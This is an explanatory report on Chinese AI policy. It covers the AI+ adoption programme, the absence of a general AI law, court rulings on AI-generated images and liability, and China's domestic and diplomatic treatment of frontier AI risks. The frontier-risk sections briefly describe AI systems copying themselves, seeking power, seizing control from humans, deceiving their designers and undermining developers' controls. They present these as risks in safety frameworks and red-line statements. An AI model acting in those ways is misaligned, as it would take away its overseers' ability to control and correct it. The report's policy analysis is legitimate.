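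He doubts that this will work as well again, mainly because there is less money. Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors still remember the crackdown on technology companies. AI is also harder to adopt. A restaurant could join a payment app in an afternoon, but as Singer points out, a hospital needs months or years to fit AI into its procedures.

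The case for AI+ rests partly on measures that require little spending. Officials can now experiment with less fear of blame if a project fails, and judges may take the call for copyright rules "adapted to AI development" as a hint to favour developers. Richer places such as Shenzhen and Shanghai could work out the problems first, and factories there are close to the companies that make robots. Sheehan still leans pessimistic. If AI does spread quickly, he expects an economic recovery, cheaper technology and persistent entrepreneurs to deserve the credit. Arcesati adds that even widespread adoption would prove little unless productivity also rose.

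The other worry is jobs. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and the Opinions call for assessing the risks to employment and steering innovation towards fields that create work. Sheehan knew of no higher-level Chinese document that had dealt directly with unemployment from AI.

### Why there was no general AI law

Shenzhen and Shanghai had already passed regulations in 2022 that combined support for the AI industry with lighter supervision. Shenzhen let companies test low-risk products that met international standards if China had no standards for them yet. Shanghai told its departments to list minor violations that would go unpunished. These regulations applied only locally, and neither city could change national law on copyright, liability or data.

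A national AI law seemed likely in 2023 and 2024, when the State Council's annual legislative plans listed a draft among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. The government published no draft, but two groups of scholars wrote their own.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, published a model law in August 2023. It would have created a national AI authority and a "negative list" of risky products. Companies would have needed a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, but only registration for everything else. A second model law, published by Zhang Linghan and other legal scholars in March 2024, had no such list. It would have placed heavier duties on "critical AI", including systems in essential infrastructure and very large foundation models, and given developers more freedom to train on copyrighted works. The scholars, like observers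 of the CAC's filing system, disagreed about whether companies should need permission in advance.

The State Council's 2025 plan no longer mentioned a draft AI law and referred only to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. The AI+ Opinions used almost the same phrase. Ministries could satisfy that wording with amendments to existing laws.

The Carnegie Endowment links the delay to the government's turn towards growth after ChatGPT, when it preferred to adjust existing rules step by step. This is plausible, since a single law would have forced ministries to settle their differences over permits, liability and copyright while the technology was changing quickly. The CAC also had less need for a general law, because it can revise its departmental rules without going to the legislature.

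Instead of passing a general AI law, the legislature's Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives AI policy a basis in a top-tier law but creates no permit system and no specific duties for AI developers.

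### How courts filled the gaps

Meanwhile, judges had to decide cases that no AI law covered. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a picture of a young woman that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. A blogger had used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court held that the man had made creative choices by selecting prompts and adjusting settings, so the picture was a work under copyright law and he was its author. It awarded him 500 yuan (about $70) and an apology. The reasoning mattered more than the small sum because it gives users of AI tools an incentive to put effort into their output. However, Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's rulings the way courts in common-law countries do, and a user who typed one short prompt might well lose.

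Two court cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, concerned AI companies' liability. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the operator of an image service to pay 10,000 yuan and block prompts that produced the character. The judges drew on the Interim Measures and faulted the company for giving users no complaints channel, warnings or labels. They did not order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, partly because it used another company's model.

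In the second case, users of a platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models and shared the models with others. Courts in Hangzhou held in 2024 that the platform had not itself copied the character but had contributed to the infringement, because it should have noticed what its users were doing and failed to act. The damages were 30,000 yuan. Both rulings tie a company's liability to the precautions it took, which is more lenient than the Interim Measures' general statement that providers are responsible as content producers. Neither ruling settled whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works without permission.

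### Does China tighten control when it feels strong?

In their history for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that these choices follow a cycle. When China's leaders believe the country is behind in technology, they loosen control to help companies grow, and when they feel strong, they tighten it again. A healthy economy also encourages tighter control, because it makes the economic cost of strict rules easier to bear. On their account, confidence and growth made the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 possible, and ChatGPT and a weak economy then led to the softer generative AI rules of 2023.

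The year 2025 is a good test of the thesis, since DeepSeek had restored the leaders' confidence. Some later events fit it. The CAC adopted its labelling rules in March, the state prepared a digital identity system that would give it more control over user data, and DeepSeek's staff faced travel restrictions. At a Politburo session in April, Xi warned of unprecedented risks from AI.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. The CAC accepted almost twice as many generative AI services as in 2024, the State Council launched its largest programme yet to spread the technology, and the general law was no longer on the agenda. The labelling rules also provide only weak support for the thesis, because their draft came out four months before R1. The limits on DeepSeek's staff were meant to keep valuable knowledge in the country and had little to do with the control of speech that dominated the earlier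 crackdown.

Singer and Sheehan expected some of this. They wrote in mid-2025 that confidence was high while the economy was weak, and that for the first time since 2017 one of these forces favored tighter control and the other looser. But that makes the thesis hard to refute, because either outcome would fit it. It explains the change of mood between 2021 and 2023 better than it explains 2025, when the NDRC promoted AI, the CAC continued to regulate its output, and security officials guarded the people who built it.

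### The proposals for the next plan

The Party's Central Committee kept both promotion and control of AI in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), adopted on 23 October, called for full implementation of AI+ so that China could "seize the high ground in AI industrial applications". It also proposed a national computing network and named embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) as a future source of growth. For chips and several other technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers, it called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs.

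The Committee asked for better laws, policies, application standards and ethical norms, but did not mention a general AI law. In 2021 the 14th Plan had put AI first among fields of frontier research, but the Party's priority now was to get AI used. The plan the legislature adopted in March 2026 kept AI+, the push for domestic AI chips and the expansion of national computing hubs, according to The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance*.

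## How did China treat the risks of the most advanced AI, at home and in diplomacy?

The tests that a public chatbot must pass before launch mainly cover content. They barely address what researchers call frontier AI risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control. Between 2023 and 2025, China's leaders began to speak about these risks, officials published a safety framework that includes them, and diplomats cited them to argue for new international rules. But no binding rule required companies to test their models for these risks.

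### How leaders came to speak about frontier risks

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people had to be able to stop it at critical moments. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, included the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of hopeful statements.

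A year later the subject reached the Party's main policy agenda. The Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024. Party leaders have often used third plenums to announce major economic reforms. The plenum's resolution promised an AI "security supervision system", as Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) words it. Others translate the phrase with "safety", since *anquan* means both. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) cites the promise as proof that AI safety had risen quickly on the Party's agenda. However, the Central Committee did not name anyone to run the system and set 2029 as the deadline for the resolution's 300 reforms, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*.

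Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and the Party's top official for science, warned about AI at Davos on 21 January 2025. He called reckless competition between countries over AI a "gray rhino", an expression for a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Chinese officials seldom call a specific risk a gray rhino, and when they did so in finance, government action tended to follow, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and took part in several of the events described below. The speech also suited the Chinese government because it wanted the United States to relax its chip controls.

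In February, the government's revised National Emergency Response Plan listed AI safety among the risks officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session, Xi Jinping treated AI as a matter of public security, grouping it with natural disasters and food safety.

Xi went further at the Politburo's session on AI in April 2025. He said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". Much of the session was about self-reliance in chips and software. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo that day, warned in a public speech three months later that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". It is not publicly known whether he gave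 the Politburo the same warning.

### Two versions of a safety framework

The most detailed official account of frontier risks comes from TC260, which worked under the CAC's guidance. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) seven weeks after the Third Plenum and replaced it with version 2.0 on 15 September 2025.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
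| Types of risk | Risks in the technology and risks in its use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment |
| Weapons | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Explains how: training data and search tools can supply the knowledge |
| Loss of control | Last item in the list of risks | Also part of a new governing principle |
| Open models | Flaws can spread from a foundation model to models built on it | Criminals could also train malicious models more easily |
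| Jobs | AI may change "traditional views on employment" | Demand for traditional labour may fall sharply |
| Grading of risks | None; only a general idea of grading systems | Five levels, from low to extremely serious |

The passage on loss of control changed less than the table might suggest. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 text repeats almost the same list and adds that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly and unexpectedly (quoted at length in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

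Version 2.0 developed the response to these risks, adding an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first and reserves the final decision for people. It also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, regard the deeper treatment of catastrophic risks as one of the main changes. One countermeasure they describe, keeping sensitive material on weapons out of training data, was already in version 1.0. They find the remedy for open models unsatisfying, since TC260 proposes only to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to the next. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the files needed to run it, the developer's circuit breaker cannot stop copies that other people run.

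The new scheme grades AI systems on a combination of how intelligent they are, what they do and how widely people use them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, also points to new guidelines for each stage of a system's life, from development to everyday use. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme to their field.

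The frameworks do not bind companies. They are technical documents that set no penalties, and TC260, the standards committee that issued them, cannot make law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first one a "toolbox" that later rules could draw on. The frameworks may still have some force in practice. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told the state television programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (CCTV News, 2026) that regulators could measure companies against version 3.0. TC260 issued that version in September 2026 with a new section on AI agents.

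Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for 24 current and future standards, including some on loss of control. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading. Although these plans had become more ambitious, the April 2025 national standard for chatbots, which companies follow, had already left out the earlier passage on deception and self-copying.

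### Scientists and the safety association

Chinese scientists had been raising these dangers since the late 2010s, and international meetings gave them a larger audience. In March 2024 Chinese and foreign experts met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that includes the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. They agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

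- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other four lines.

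The statement had no official force. Still, TC260's first framework, published six months later, lists the dangers addressed by the first four red lines, but not the fifth. When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, participants said that some existing systems had the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls.

Yao is also a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They launched it in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks under the industry ministry. In Chinese it is called a "network", which is more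 accurate than "association".

The British and American institutes are government bodies that test, for example, whether companies' models can assist with biological or cyber attacks. The Chinese association does no testing. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that by October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's supervision system to become a Chinese safety institute with domestic powers, but in their view the government had instead created a platform for talking to foreigners.

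State support is real but hard to define. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at the NDRC, said publicly that the founders had acted "with the support of the government". Singer, Elmgren and Guest argued earlier that year, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, that the government probably gave this support mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. A loose coalition also meant the government did not have to choose among rival institutions.

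Some of the members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with the results of tests on 18 leading models. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception, and the laboratory used evaluation software from the British institute. The research was voluntary and gave no one the power to stop a release.

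### What companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments. An industry alliance organised the commitments with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open, and advance research on frontier safety.

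CAICT then asked the signatories to report by March 2025 on what they had done. The results came out in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, along with a revised text and the names of five new signatories. The revision added the prevention of risks "in frontier fields" but did not define the phrase. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the 43 published practices too generic to show what any single company did.

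DeepSeek's role is disputed. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that the company was conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commented on their article that this round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the first. Concordia AI wrote that the five newcomers joined the original 17, which supports the view that DeepSeek had not withdrawn. Generic summaries cannot show whether it kept its promises.

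Three Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, a set of international promises that began at the AI summit in May 2024. Developers who join promise to define the level of risk at which they would stop. By October 2025 none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, according to Elmgren and colleagues, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

### From Bletchley to Shanghai

China's diplomatic programme began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It called on governments to keep AI under human control, to test systems according to their risk, and to discuss an international AI institution within the UN. It also defended each country's equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive blocs and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of technology. The last point was clearly aimed at US chip controls.

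Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain, alongside the United States. It took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which the United States and Britain both signed. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The Paris text was mainly about developing AI, so signing it required little of China. But Xi sent a vice premier as his special representative, a more senior official than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley.

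China was more comfortable at the UN, where developing countries have a majority. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on building AI capacity by consensus, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The non-binding resolution calls for help with skills, infrastructure and access to technology so that poorer countries can benefit from AI. It covers only civilian uses and contains little about frontier risks.

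China addressed these risks again in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it presented at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. The plan's 13 proposals include shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, an international system for exchanging information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The plan supported a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governance, but did not name a Chinese body to carry out its own proposals.

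Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Officials gave it three tasks: cooperation on innovation, help for countries that lag behind, and coordination of governance. They published no membership rules or timetable in July. Geopolitechs expected the new body, whose first two tasks are about spreading the technology, to replace the safety association as China's main channel for AI safety abroad.

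### Talks with the United States and military AI

Chinese and American officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden administration had pushed for the talks, but Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder", according to Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House and was speaking in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Chinese officials resented US export controls. In Geneva they protested against US restrictions, while the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement.

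No second round followed that year. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, openly dismissed AI safety, so by then the US government did not want the talks either. In March it put the Beijing Academy of AI, one of the safety association's founders, on a trade blacklist, which was likely to discourage technical exchanges even where they remained legal. The two governments did not formally return to the subject until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to set up a new dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

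The main result of the earlier contacts came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on a way to verify this. Their statement also did not rule out AI in other parts of nuclear command, such as early warning. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, later called a complete ban on such uses unrealistic and proposed agreeing on red lines.

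China has called for restraint in military AI but endorsed only some international commitments. In a position paper of December 2021, it urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. It endorsed the call to action at the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. In an arms control white paper of 27 November 2025, China repeated its demand for human control and promised to avoid an AI arms race. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the white paper also called the risks from AI combined with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", apparently a first for a central government document. The white paper did not discuss AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats.

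### How serious was the concern?

There is a good case that much of this was positioning. China gained a reputation for responsibility while Washington was losing interest in AI safety, and it did so through speeches and documents that obliged it to do little. Its safety language also served other aims. TC260's first framework counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software among the safety risks of AI, restating in technical terms a complaint from the Global AI Governance Initiative. The association talks mostly to foreigners, and the companies' promises are vague.

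The domestic record is harder to explain as an effort to impress foreigners, which would not have required China to put AI in its emergency plan or discuss it in Politburo sessions. Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260's framework was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, rather than audiences abroad. It came with an official English translation, but the CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where China promoted AI+ cooperation instead.

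CAICT, a state think tank, ranked the risks of AI for a domestic audience in a report of 24 November 2025. It weighed each risk by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over a highly advanced AI a medium-to-low priority, below data leaks from chatbots, because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

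The ranking is weaker evidence of indifference than it appears, because a method that marks down immature technology will give a modest rank to almost any disaster that has not yet happened. CAICT also tested for dangers it could already measure. It examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. In one group of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

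CAICT's work on less immediate dangers was thin. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had warned about them in July. CAICT's safety benchmark had at first covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity in AI systems, but its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out. CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

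Even the basic terms were unsettled. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of "loss of control" for AI in the Chinese literature. Zhou Hui, who had led work on one of the two model AI laws, wanted the State Council to be able to suspend dangerous AI development, but acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether the country needed a general AI law.

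The concern therefore seems to have been real and growing among scientists and some officials, but to have carried much less weight than economic growth or content control. When Sheehan asked people involved in version 2.0 what its passages on safety meant, they said that the issue was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories tested for frontier risks far less than American ones did, and he suspects that the heavy burden of the government's other AI rules was one reason.
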